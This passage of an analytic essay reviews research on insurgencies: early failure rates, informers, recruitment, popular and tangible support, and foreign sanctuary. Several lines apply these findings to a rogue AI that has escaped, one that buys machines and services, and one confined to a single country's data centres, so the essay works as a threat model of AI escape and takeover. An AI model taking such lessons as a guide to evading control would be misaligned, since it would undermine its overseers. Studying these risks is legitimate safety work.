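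The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only sixteen groups. If Uganda's groups were a random sample of new groups everywhere, the true share that become viable could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 52 percent, which would put the corrected win rate between 3 and 21 percent. None of the sixteen took power. That is a little worse than the calculation implies, but if four viable groups each had a 40 percent chance of winning, all four would lose about one time in eight.

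The 10 percent figure is rough, but it is a better starting point than RAND's 40 percent for a rogue AI that has just escaped.

### Early deaths outside Uganda

The claim that 90 percent of terrorist groups die within a year, which writers on terrorism often repeat, predates any global dataset of such groups. Brian Phillips's *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (2017) traces it to a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport, who wrote "perhaps as many as 90 percent". Rapoport limited the claim to left-wing groups in a later edition, but few of those who quote it noticed.

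Across the eight largest global datasets, Phillips found that an average of 52 percent of groups did not outlast their first year. The share ranged from 25 to 74 percent, below the 90 percent claim that Phillips was checking. Left-wing groups ended somewhat sooner than religious or ethnic ones, but far fewer than 90 percent of them ended in their first year.

The differences between datasets are more informative than the average. Three lists of roughly 600 groups each have first-year failure rates of 25 to 28 percent. Three lists of more than 2,000 groups, all drawn from the Global Terrorism Database, have rates of 68 to 74 percent. Small, short-lived groups are the easiest to overlook, so longer lists tend to include a larger share of groups that failed early. However, the longer lists may count the same group twice under different names, and they include some drug cartels.

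Jones and Libicki's list of 648 terrorist groups, about 27 of which won, is one of the three shorter lists. If it leaves out many groups that quickly failed, the 10 percent win rate among groups that ended is also too high. The same 27 winners would be about 1 percent of the 2,437 names on the longest list. That figure is too low, since some of those names are aliases and some of the groups were still active, but it gives an idea of how much the win rate depends on which list is used.

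A terrorist group can survive its first year without passing Lewis's test of viability, since a cell can set off one bomb a year for a decade without ever holding a camp. Better evidence on how small groups progress to war comes from the Armed Groups Dataset, which covers 1970 to 2012. The political scientist Iris Malone built it to include groups below the usual thresholds of violence. Michael Rubin and Malone use it in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (2024), where they write that most armed groups stay in their early phase until they cease to exist. They count even low-intensity campaigns as civil wars if the violence is organised and sustained, so groups that never reach civil war are very weak.

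Rubin and Malone then asked which groups escalate to civil war. They looked at traits that affect a group's ability to fight, such as whether it had a political wing or members with combat experience. Groups with these strengths were more likely to attract a foreign sponsor. Once the model included the traits that predicted sponsorship, adding sponsorship itself did little to improve its predictions of which groups escalated. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, had backing from Egypt, Iraq and Libya but never escalated to civil war, while Peru's Shining Path did without any foreign backer. Rubin and Malone call their conclusions preliminary because the dataset does not record when support began.

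An armed group's combat experience and political wing usually come from the organisation or movement it grew out of. Jessica Braithwaite and Kathleen Cunningham's *When Organizations Rebel* introduced the Foundations of Rebel Group Emergence (FORGE) dataset, which traces rebel groups in the civil conflicts of 1946 to 2011 back to their parent organisations. *Armed group formation in civil war* (Shesterinina and Livesey, 2024) distinguishes three origins: a wider protest movement, a small insurgent core, and a faction that breaks away from the state. Lewis's argument about secrecy fits the insurgent core best. It fits a breakaway faction such as a mutinous regiment less well, because the regiment starts with weapons and trained men but its location is already known.

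FORGE cannot show whether an existing organisation improves a new group's odds of survival, because it covers only groups that reached a recorded conflict. A party whose armed wing collapsed after a few arrests would be missing from both FORGE and RAND's list.

### Informers in every village

Lewis concludes that a government prevents rebellion mainly by knowing what goes on in its villages, whereas other scholars have stressed armies, roads and public services. She considers it decisive whether an official hears about strangers with guns in time. In her doctoral thesis, *How Rebellion Begins* (2012), she argues that domestic intelligence services also deter people from trying to rebel, because they know that someone will report them.

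Museveni seems to have reached the same conclusion from his own years as a rebel. By Merriman's account of the talk, every village in Uganda has a security representative, and Lewis gave this as a main reason no rebel groups were operating in the country in 2020. She also acknowledged that the same network helps to make Uganda a very repressive state. The evidence that the network prevents rebellion is a before-and-after comparison in one country. Other things changed in Uganda over those years, and people may also have stopped rebelling because they had watched so many rebels lose.

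Uganda may be unusual in other ways. Epstein suggests it may have had more insurgencies than any other African country. Its state had largely collapsed by 1986, and Museveni had just shown that 26 men could end up running it. Several former rebel leaders told Lewis that his success had made their own seem possible. His example probably drew in people with little preparation, which would raise the failure rate. The state's weakness should have lowered that rate by making hidden camps harder to find.

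Lewis limits her argument to rural areas of weak states. Douek objects that such states are prone to rebellion by definition, so studying only them cannot explain why rebellion starts in some kinds of state and not others. In strong states, fewer groups try to rebel, and presumably an even larger share of them fail early.

Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups active in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Haakon Gjerløw, in a note on the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that only 32 percent of them appear in the UCDP list, compared with 7 of 16, or 44 percent, in Uganda. The standard data therefore miss at least as large a share of groups in the wider region. This doesn't show how many of the 83 would have passed her test of viability, and Uganda's 4 in 16 remains the only complete count of viable groups here.

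Village intelligence also has a geographical limit. The ADF, one of the four viable groups, crossed into Congo and survived there. In June 2023 its fighters came back and killed about forty people, most of them pupils, at a school in western Uganda.

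## Recruits and informers

A rebel group that survives its first months still depends on its neighbours' silence, but to grow it also needs some of them to join. Joining is a much bigger step than keeping quiet because it means risking one's life for years, so a movement with thousands of sympathisers may recruit only a few dozen fighters from among them.

### Why anyone joins

Suppose a rebel victory would be worth $10,000 to each villager, and one extra fighter raises the rebels' chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. A villager who joins raises their own expected gain by $10 and may well die fighting. If the rebels win without them, they get the $10,000 anyway. Because of this free-rider problem, a whole village can want a rebellion to succeed while nobody joins it.

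In simplified form, a person joins if

reward for joining + (benefit expected from a rebel victory × rise in the rebels' chances if this person joins) > risk and hardship of fighting

The middle term is nearly always tiny, so rebels have to raise the reward or make staying at home look worse.

Recruits may join for money or for something less tangible. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* cites research that found many fighters in Sierra Leone wanted loot and drug profits, while rebels in El Salvador wanted revenge or a part in making history. Each new recruit leaves less loot for the others but does not reduce what they gain from revenge.

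People also join armed groups for protection. Where soldiers treat every young man as a suspect, staying at home is dangerous too, and an armed group may be the safer place. Social ties also draw people in, since they want the respect of friends who have joined and fear their contempt. *Recruitment and Allegiance*, by the political scientist Scott Gates (2002), models how geography, ethnicity and ideology shape who joins and who deserts. Coercion makes refusal more dangerous than fighting, as it did when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children. But abducted fighters run away when they can, and they can then reveal where the camp is.

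Data from Iraq don't fit the idea that people rebel mainly for pay, which predicts more rebels where more people are out of work and cheap to hire. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) found that districts with more unemployment had, if anything, fewer attacks on American, allied and Iraqi government forces. The relationship is weak, and it disappears once the analysis accounts for how violent a district already was, but the findings give no reason to think that jobs alone would have ended the insurgency.

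### How one person can stop a movement

The risk of joining also depends on how many others have joined, because the police can't arrest everyone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of a hundred on the edge of a riot, but ten people are enough to show how it works:

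| Town | Thresholds of its ten people | Average threshold | How many join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |

In town A, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, and the person with threshold 1 joins. The person with threshold 2 then joins those two, and so on until all ten have joined. Town B differs in one person, who needs to see two others act instead of one. The person with threshold 0 still starts, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the movement ends with one member. In town C, the gap in thresholds comes later, so the movement stops at five members.

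The table uses Granovetter's rule, under which the total who have joined by each round equals the number of people whose threshold is no higher than the previous round's total. Larger groups can be just as sensitive to small differences in thresholds. If the thresholds of a hundred people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about four people end up taking part when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins when it is 13.

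Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what a crowd does. A reporter would describe town A as full of radicals and town B as a quiet place with one troublemaker, although nine of the ten residents are the same. An opinion poll wouldn't distinguish the towns. Whom the police arrest also matters a great deal to a government. If they arrest town A's resident with threshold 1 before anything happens, the movement stops at one person, but if they arrest the resident with threshold 9, the other nine still join.

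The model assumes that everyone can see how many have joined and that nobody drops out, which suits a riot better than an underground movement. It also leaves out the possibility that people talk to each other before deciding. If the two people in town B with a threshold of 2 trust each other, they can agree to join together. Each can then count the other and the instigator, which meets the threshold, and all ten end up joining. That may be one reason rebels recruit through families, schools and old army units, where people can trust such promises.

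### Rich rebels and poor ones

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) that money can harm a rebel group because its leader has no direct way to tell believers from people who want the pay. A group with diamonds, drug money or a generous sponsor can offer rewards at once, so it attracts both. A poor group can only promise rewards, such as land or a post after a victory that may be ten years away, and this screens out people who want money now.

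*Inside Rebellion* (Weinstein 2006) extends the argument to how rebels behave. Groups of believers can police themselves and have reason to treat civilians well, while groups of opportunists loot and kill with less restraint. Weinstein's example of the first kind is Museveni's National Resistance Army, and his example of the second is Renamo in Mozambique, which Rhodesia and then South Africa backed.

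Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín, a Colombian political scientist, offers the FARC as a counterexample. It earned a great deal from the cocaine trade, but it paid its fighters no wage and disciplined them harshly, so an opportunist had little reason to join. Poverty also doesn't guarantee restraint. Shining Path in the Peruvian highlands is one of Weinstein's committed groups, yet in 1983 it massacred 69 people in and around the village of Lucanamarca.

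Opportunists sometimes win. Charles Taylor's forces in Liberia lived off timber, diamonds and looting, and Taylor became president in 1997. The Revolutionary United Front in neighbouring Sierra Leone supported itself in much the same way but was defeated. Weinstein's argument is convincing about who joins for money, but less convincing about how the group then develops, because leaders can choose how to spend money and whom to punish. Researchers have done little to test whether recruitment methods affect rebels' chances of winning.

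### Informing for whoever is in charge

During a war, fear has a large part in deciding who informs. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that most civilians cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live, whatever they think of it. The side in control can protect those who inform for it and punish those who inform against it. With informers it can use selective violence, aimed at particular people for what they have done. Without them it can only use indiscriminate violence, such as shelling a village because rebels may be there. Kalyvas distinguishes five levels of control:

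| Who controls the area | Whom civilians inform for | Violence that Kalyvas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Government | Little by the government, which has few enemies left there |
| Government, mostly | Mostly the government | Selective killing by the government |
| Neither side | Hardly anyone informs | Little selective killing by either side |
| Rebels, mostly | Mostly the rebels | Selective killing by the rebels |
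| Rebels, fully | Rebels | Little by the rebels, but the government may strike indiscriminately |

Surprisingly, selective killings should be rare in the most evenly contested villages (the middle row), because informers there risk revenge from the other side that same night. Kalyvas found roughly this pattern in villages in southern Greece during the 1940s.

On this account, informers help a side to clear a village, which leads more villagers to inform. A small early advantage can therefore grow, for rebels as well as for governments.

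Helping a government can be dangerous even where it has control. Weinstein writes that government soldiers came to the Ugandan village of Lukumbi in 1981 looking for rebels, and frightened people sometimes told them what they knew. One man volunteered to guide the soldiers to a camp, but they shot him from behind on the way because they thought he was leading them into an ambush. Few others are likely to have volunteered after that.

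### A model of the decision to report

Berman and colleagues modeled the choice to inform as a game with three players. The government chooses how much to spend on public services and on military effort, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt, and the community then decides whether to report the rebels. The model assumes that somebody in the community knows who the rebels are, and that the government can stop them if it finds out. Tips are anonymous, so in the basic version rebels can't take revenge for them.

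A community reports if

services from the government + harm from rebel violence > the community's preference for rebel rule

Neither the government nor the rebels know exactly how strong that preference is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, services are worth 2 to the community, and rebel violence harms it by 3. The community reports if its preference is below 5, the sum of the two, which happens half the time. If services rise to 4, it reports 70 percent of the time. If the government secures an area 80 percent of the time when it gets tips, and never without them, the extra services raise its chance of control from 40 to 56 percent.

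Rebels could bring the chance of a tip back to one half by cutting the harm they do from 3 to 1. The model therefore predicts that better services lead rebels to attack less. This holds even if they attack only soldiers, because those attacks also harm bystanders. The model also predicts that a government that doesn't care about people's welfare will still provide services to get information.

The result depends on the community losing the services if the rebels take over. People have no reason to report rebels to protect a road that will stay open whoever rules, and Berman and colleagues show that their main prediction fails if all services are like this. Some officials do make aid conditional on local attitudes to the insurgents. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who ran such projects in Afghanistan, 61 percent said they would halt one if local support for the insurgents increased.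 The prediction also fails if rebel violence hurts the community just as much under government control, since reporting then does nothing to reduce the harm.

### Testing the model in Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts in ten half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. They used data on 168,730 attacks recorded by the American-led Coalition and on about $3.1 billion spent on 29,975 local projects. Nearly all of that money came from a fund that let American officers pay for things like schools and water supplies.

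Districts that received more of the money had more attacks, because officers spent most where violence was already high. But when changes within each district were compared, more spending went with fewer attacks. Nearly all of this effect came from 2007 and 2008, when each extra dollar per resident went with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months. The average over the whole war was 58.6 attacks per 100,000 people every six months. From 2004 to 2006 the spending had no measurable effect.

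Per dollar spent, projects of $50,000 or less were associated with a fall in attacks more than five times as large as that for local projects in general. Other reconstruction programmes, which included most of the big contracts, showed no reduction. Berman and colleagues think that local officers knew better what people wanted when they could approve a project themselves. Their model also predicts this result, because people don't give information in return for a service they don't value.

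The result is harder to interpret because in 2007 the United States also sent more troops and moved many of them out of large bases and into neighbourhoods, and Sunni tribes were turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq. Any of these changes could have made the projects look effective. Berman and colleagues allowed for separate trends in each district, and the small projects still outperformed the large ones, even though the large ones needed more troops to guard them. This is some evidence that the troops alone don't explain the projects' apparent effect. However, *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, a later study, found reconstruction in Afghanistan ineffective.

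Mobile phones provide a cleaner test because they make informing safer without changing what anyone thinks of the rebels. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) studied 2,416 phone towers that came into service between 2004 and 2009 across 63 Iraqi districts. Slow officials and disputes over land titles made the timing of each tower fairly random, and violence doesn't seem to have affected it much.

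In the strictest version of the district analysis, a typical increase of 1.8 new towers was associated with 1.1 fewer attacks the following month, or about 10 percent of the average. That estimate is only weakly significant, and the effect faded after about two months. In the second analysis, which is more persuasive, Shapiro and Weidmann compared attacks in the 120 days before and after 1,859 towers came into service, and separated towers that brought a signal to new areas from those that only added capacity. If the company had simply built towers where it expected violence to fall, attacks should have fallen around both kinds. Instead, compared with attacks around the other towers, those around towers that brought new coverage fell by about 40 percent of the average level. Roadside bombs declined most clearly, even though insurgents could use phones to set them off.

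Phones also let governments eavesdrop, which helps them catch commanders who move around a whole district. But that would not explain a fall in violence concentrated around individual phone towers. Shapiro and Weidmann therefore think tips from residents caused most of the fall, although the records that could settle the question are secret.

Insurgents in Iraq spared the phone network and threatened companies that were slow to extend it, while the Taliban in Afghanistan destroyed towers and ordered others to shut down at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, attribute such differences to two opposing effects of phones, which help rebels coordinate but also help civilians inform on them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the state's ability to act on tips. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) found that armed conflict in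 Africa became slightly more likely where phone coverage arrived. Part of that increase may reflect better reporting of violence, but many African governments also lack the means to act on tips.

### How terror loses support

Threats against informers work best when rebels can find out who informed. Indiscriminate terror against civilians gives people a reason to inform and doesn't help rebels identify those who do. In Anbar, the western province at the centre of Iraq's Sunni revolt, residents had known for years who the insurgents were. Anger at al-Qaeda in Iraq's violence helped turn them against the group, and in late spring 2006 some local leaders began sharing what they knew with American and Iraqi forces. Attacks rose in June and July, then fell steadily until the end of 2007.

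Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro found in 2012 that insurgent attacks in Iraq went down after insurgents killed civilians and up after Coalition forces did. The model predicts this if civilians give or withhold information to punish whichever side hurt them.

Broader data support this. RAND's 2010 study of 89 insurgencies found 24 in which the rebels and their cause differed in popularity, often because the rebels had lost support through their treatment of the population. In its forecasting model, widespread terror by the rebels, compared with no terror, moves a war's score 0.60 points towards a government victory. An active foreign sponsor moves the score about twice as far in the opposite direction. Some of the causation may be reversed, since losing rebels sometimes turn to terror because they can do little else.

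### Popular rebels and unpopular ones

RAND's ratings of how popular rebels were in the area where they fought look unimpressive until one takes out the wars over secession and autonomy, in which popular rebels were often outnumbered:

| Rebels' popularity | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
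| All wars: high | 15 | 12 | unclear | 4 | 56% | unclear |
| All wars: medium | 7 | 5 | unclear | 3 | 58% | unclear |
| All wars: low | 4 | 11 | unclear | 9 | 27% | unclear |
| Without secession: high | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 83% | 63% |
| Without secession: medium | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 78% | 44% |
| Without secession: low | 4 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 27% | 25% |

(RAND's table for all wars has only 12 mixed outcomes instead of 19, so those figures are unusable. The lower half of the table has one rebel win too many, the same slip as in its table of rebel aims.)

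Excluding the secessionist wars, popular insurgents won 10 and lost 2, while unpopular ones won 4 and lost 11. If popularity made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred.

The government's popularity predicts the result at least as well. Rebels won 23 of 35 wars against governments that RAND rated as unpopular, but only 3 of 19 against all other governments. Unpopular rebels can therefore win if people dislike the government even more, or if they dislike both sides and nobody bothers to inform.

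### Supplies without sympathy

Popular support helps rebels largely because it brings them tangible support, which they can sometimes get without being popular. A separate RAND study, *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), examined 30 insurgencies that began between 1978 and 1998 and counted each mixed outcome as a win for the side that did better. By that count, governments won 8 and lost 22. Governments disrupted at least three sources of tangible support in every win and no more than two in any loss.

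In 25 of the 30 wars, the side with majority support in the area of fighting also had the advantage in tangible support. The other five show what happened when the two came apart:

| War | Whom most people in the area backed | Rebels' tangible support | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | Government | Kept, mainly from abroad | Rebels |
| Rwanda | Government | Kept, mainly from abroad | Rebels |
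| Tajikistan | Government | Kept, mainly from abroad | Rebels |
| Turkey | Not the government | Much reduced | Government |
| Croatia | Not the government | Much reduced | Government |

The side with tangible support won every time. The same could hold for a rogue AI, which could buy machines and services even if nobody sympathised with it.

A perfect record over 30 wars is somewhat suspicious, because RAND measured tangible support in the phase that decided each war, when a winning government will almost by definition be cutting off recruits and money. The measure may therefore partly describe victory rather than explain it. There are also only five divergent wars, and one of them, Croatia's, was conventional. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) studied the same wars again in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* and wrote only that tangible support "appears to be a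 critical center of gravity".

### Does popularity come before success?

Hindsight may bias RAND's popularity ratings, and winning also creates supporters. In Granovetter's model, people join because others already have, and in Kalyvas's, they cooperate with whichever side has gained control. A survey taken just before victory could show a large majority supporting rebels who had few supporters two years earlier.

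In Anbar, by contrast, al-Qaeda in Iraq lost local support before it was defeated. It was still strong there when local leaders turned on it, and the lasting fall in attacks came afterwards, so defeat can't have caused the loss of support. Sympathy wasn't the only thing that changed, though, because American forces later paid many of the tribesmen who switched sides.

Evidence from phone towers separates the effect of informing from that of sympathy more clearly. A new tower gave residents no reason to like the insurgents less, but attacks around it still fell. Many residents had presumably opposed the insurgents all along and kept quiet because informing was dangerous. Popularity probably helps rebels win, but a movement can also survive for years among people who dislike it if they have no safe way to report it.

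## Sanctuary

A tip is only useful to a government that can act on it. A shopkeeper in the Pakistani city of Quetta might have known which house a Taliban commander slept in, but the Afghan police could not go there and arrest him. Rebels with a sanctuary out of the government's reach therefore depend less on the people around them keeping quiet. In RAND's 2010 data, rebels willingly hosted by a neighbouring country won far more often than rebels with no host, but it is hard to tell how much the sanctuary itself helped and how much any other support from the host did.

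### What rebels do with a safe area

Rebels need somewhere to recover from defeats. In 1948 the Greek army drove communist guerrillas out of some of their mountain bases, but according to RAND, the guerrillas crossed the border, regrouped and returned to new positions.

Training is noisy and keeps many people in one place for weeks. Stores of food, ammunition and medicine are hard to hide and too heavy to move quickly. Rebels need less training and smaller stores in a country full of weapons and veterans. Al-Qaeda in Iraq included former soldiers and took munitions from old army bunkers, so its members could build bombs in a garage or a farmhouse.

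Leaders also need to meet, plan and settle disputes, which is difficult if they move every night. The Taliban's leaders could do all this in Quetta, and they quickly replaced commanders who died or were captured.

A safe area also lets rebels choose when to fight. A hypothetical group of 1,000 fighters might recruit 20 people a month and lose 50 in each month of fighting. If the army can force it to fight all year, it shrinks by 360 a year and is gone in less than three years. If it can withdraw across a border for half of each year, it shrinks by only 60 a year and lasts more than sixteen years. If it fights for four months a year, it grows. The Taliban followed a similar pattern, recovering in Pakistan over the winter.

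### Willing and unwilling hosts

RAND recorded whether each rebel movement could retreat to a neighbouring country, and whether the host was willing (voluntary sanctuary) or not (involuntary):

| Sanctuary in a neighbouring country | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 19% | 14% |
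| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 30% |
| Voluntary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 63% | 48% |

If sanctuary made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would appear less than one time in a hundred. Wars against colonial or white minority rule explain part of the gap, because rebels nearly always won them and often had friendly neighbours. But even if all eight rebel victories in those wars were in the bottom row, rebels with willing hosts would still have won 12 of the other 24 decided cases, or 50 percent.

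RAND's text does not match its table. The text reports that rebels without sanctuary won 3 of 22 wars, but the table lists 21 finished wars in that category. The text also reports that rebels with sanctuary won 23 of 52 "clearly decided" conflicts, or 44 percent, but 14 of those 52 had mixed outcomes. Rebels with sanctuary won 61 percent of the 38 conflicts that were decided.

The table covers only shelter in neighbouring countries, so rebels with a secure base in their own mountains appear in the top row if no neighbour sheltered them. RAND thinks internal sanctuary may be as valuable as a willing host, but that cannot be tested with these figures.

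Rebels with unwilling hosts did no better than average, so RAND inferred that willing hosts matter mainly because they bring other help, such as money and arms. Of the 14 movements with unwilling hosts, five had no outside support and three had only a little. Such rebels also tend to be in remote jungle or mountains, far from roads and supplies.

Six decided cases are far too few to support this inference, though it is plausible. If one of the three defeats had been a victory, rebels with unwilling hosts would have won 67 percent of the time, more often than rebels with willing hosts.

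RAND's forecasting model is a better test because it includes both sanctuary and state sponsorship. It codes sanctuary as 0 for none, 1 for involuntary and 2 for voluntary, and each step moves a war's score 0.256 points towards the rebels. Voluntary sanctuary therefore moves the score 0.51 points compared with no sanctuary, not much less than the 0.59-point difference between having an active state sponsor and having none.

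The sanctuary weight is 1.98 times its standard error of 0.129, just short of the ratio of about 2.00 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level with this many wars and variables. The shortfall is too small to matter in practice.

Sanctuary itself probably helps insurgents. If it were only a sign of sponsorship, its weight should have dropped to around zero once the model included sponsorship, and it did not. However, the model records sponsorship only as present, absent or withdrawn, so some of sanctuary's weight may reflect hosts that gave more support than other sponsors.

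It is also hard to say which hosts are willing. RAND counted sanctuary as voluntary even where the host merely put up with the rebels. Byman (2005) argued in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* that a state may help a group as much by leaving a border unpoliced or ignoring fundraising as by assisting it deliberately. Some hosts also change their policy from year to year. Between 2003 and 2009, Syria at various times helped, ignored and obstructed foreign fighters on their way to Iraq.

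### Why armies stop at the border

*Rebels Without Borders* (Salehyan 2006) found that 159 of the 291 rebel groups with reliable records, or 55 percent, had operated at least partly from another country. Of those, 99 had extensive foreign bases. The data include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths, so they cover many wars smaller than those on RAND's list.

A government may know exactly where an insurgent camp is in a neighbouring country and still leave it alone, because attacking it violates the neighbour's sovereignty and could start a second war. Occupying the area can lead to years of fighting. Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 to destroy Palestinian bases and then fought Lebanese militias for almost two decades. Even a small operation can damage relations with the neighbour. In December 2004 Colombia bribed Venezuelan guardsmen to seize a senior member of the FARC who was living in Caracas,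 and Venezuela recalled its ambassador and suspended commercial relations.

This protection matters most at the start, when one successful raid could destroy a group. Charles Taylor began his war in Liberia in December 1989 with a few dozen lightly armed men. They crossed from Ivory Coast and could retreat there when the army came. Rebels killed the president within a year.

Salehyan also estimated that a typical conflict had a 77 percent chance of continuing for another year if the rebels had no foreign base, 89 percent if they made limited use of one, and 95 percent if they had extensive bases. If those chances stayed the same every year, the wars would last about four, nine and twenty years on average.

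Part of this pattern may be reverse causation, since movements that last longer have more time to set up bases abroad. Comparisons based on where ethnic groups live are less likely to be affected, because groups rarely move to a border in order to rebel. In data for 1980 to 2000, groups concentrated along an international border were involved in political violence in 42 percent of observations, compared with 17 percent for other groups. The difference remained after Salehyan controlled for discrimination and for relatives across the border, and groups concentrated in the interior were not significantly more violent than scattered ones. However, borderlands are often remote and poorly governed, which could account for some of the difference.

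RAND's figures on duration suggest that a longer war isn't necessarily more successful for the rebels. Foreign bases also make it harder to end a war by agreement. The government can't easily check whether rebels in another country have disarmed, and the rebels can start fighting again as long as the host lets them stay.

Hosts are often rivals of the government under attack, or states too weak to expel the rebels. Refugees can also be an important source of recruits, because they may have lost their homes to the government and have little to do in a camp. Salehyan estimates that having 100,000 refugees in neighbouring countries raised the chance that a war would continue from 78 to 86 percent.

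### When a host gives rebels up

Arsenault and Bacon (2014) write in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* that the terrorist groups that posed the greatest and longest-lasting threats to their enemies all had a safe haven. Their examples include the Tamil Tigers, the FARC and al-Qaeda. But a list of successful groups doesn't show how many others had a haven and failed.

Carter (2012), in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, studied which terrorist groups survived and which failed. He found that resources from a state sponsor helped a group hold together. But when the sponsor also provided a safe haven, the government the group was attacking was more likely to destroy it by force.

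Carter's explanation is that the host has its own territory to protect. Once the target government learns where the group is living, it can threaten to attack the group there. The host can avoid this by passing on what it knows about the group, which is usually a lot, including where the camps are and who runs them. Suppose that sheltering the group brings the host 10 units of benefit and an attack on its soil would do it 100 units of harm. The host then does better to betray the group once the chance of an attack exceeds 10 percent.

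Syria faced a choice like this over the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting Turkey. The PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, lived in Syria for years. In October 1998 Turkey threatened to use force, and Syria made him leave. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya four months later.

Carter's study and RAND's cover different groups, so their results don't necessarily conflict. RAND's list leaves out any small group whose host gave it up early. A large movement can survive betrayal by one host if it has fighters at home or a second neighbour to turn to, but a small one based entirely in one country may not. The same would be true of a rogue AI confined to one country's data centres.

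### Greece loses its northern border

The Greek communists lost their main host, Yugoslavia, in the middle of a war. Their guerrilla force, the Democratic Army of Greece, also had havens in Albania and Bulgaria. When Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, fell out with the Soviet Union in 1948, the Greek communists sided with Moscow. Tito closed the border in July 1949.

The guerrillas had to abandon their Yugoslav camps. According to RAND's 2013 case study, the closure trapped several thousand fighters in Yugoslavia and in Thrace, in north-eastern Greece. Albania stayed open but could not supply the guerrillas adequately. The war ended later that year.

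The guerrillas had other problems by then. They had switched to conventional warfare, which exposed them to the air force and to an army that grew to nearly 200,000, about ten times their number. American money and advisers were strengthening it. From January 1949 a new commander, Alexander Papagos, cleared one district at a time and moved more than 800,000 villagers out of the guerrillas' reach. The guerrillas had already alienated many peasants by seizing food, taking hostages and sending almost 30,000 children to Eastern Europe.

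The Greek insurgents were already on the defensive by early summer 1949, before Tito closed the border. The closure therefore did not turn the war against them, but it helps explain why they never recovered. After their defeats in 1948 they had rested abroad and returned, and in 1949 they could no longer do so on the same scale. Tito also cut off their supplies when he closed the border, so we can't tell from the Greek war whether the refuge or the supplies mattered more.

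### The Taliban in Pakistan

American and allied Afghan forces broke the Taliban's army in late 2001. The survivors crossed into Pakistan, where the leaders based themselves in Quetta and many fighters settled in the tribal areas along the border. By 2006 the Taliban had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan.

Researchers have disagreed about whether Pakistan hosted the Taliban willingly. Salehyan classed Pakistan as a weak state, because the Taliban had regrouped there despite its cooperation with the United States. RAND considered the sanctuary voluntary in effect, citing reports that parts of the Pakistani government were helping the Taliban even while the army fought them. RAND's table lists the war as ongoing, so it leaves out the Taliban's eventual victory. Including it would bring the voluntary row to 21 insurgent wins in 33 decided cases (64 percent),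 or the involuntary row to 4 in 7 (57 percent).

The United States could attack the Taliban in Pakistan only with drones and occasional raids. In May 2016 a drone strike there killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, and the Taliban named a successor within days. Pakistan had more power over the Taliban leaders living there. It arrested Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's second-in-command, in 2010 and held him until 2018, after which he led the Taliban's negotiations with the United States.

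The Americans agreed in February 2020 to withdraw, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Sanctuary kept the Taliban in the war until their strongest enemy left. It does not explain why the Afghan army then collapsed so quickly. The Taliban also had other advantages, including support in rural Pashtun areas, income from drugs and a weak opponent in Kabul.

Pakistan has since accused the Taliban of sheltering Pakistani militants in Afghanistan. In October 2025 the two countries fought along their border.

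### Idlib

In Syria, rebels won from an internal sanctuary that a foreign army protected. They captured the north-western city of Idlib in 2015, and an Islamist group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), later came to dominate the surrounding area. Syrian forces with Russian air support retook much of this territory in 2019 and early 2020, and might well have taken the rest if the foreign army had not protected it.

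Turkey had stationed troops there because it feared another wave of refugees. When an air strike killed more than 30 of them in February 2020, Turkey attacked the Syrian army in return. A week later, Turkey and Russia agreed to a ceasefire that largely froze the front line.

HTS spent more than four years behind that line preparing for another war. It taxed trade through the crossing into Turkey, set up a civilian administration, opened a military college and built drones. It also waited for a good moment to attack. By November 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and a war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for the Syrian government. HTS and its allies attacked on 27 November. They held most of Aleppo within days and took Damascus on 8 December, as President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

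Much of the Syrian army barely fought, so the rebels probably won quickly more because the government had decayed than because of anything they learned in Idlib. But without a safe area, they would not have had an organised force ready when the government was at its weakest.

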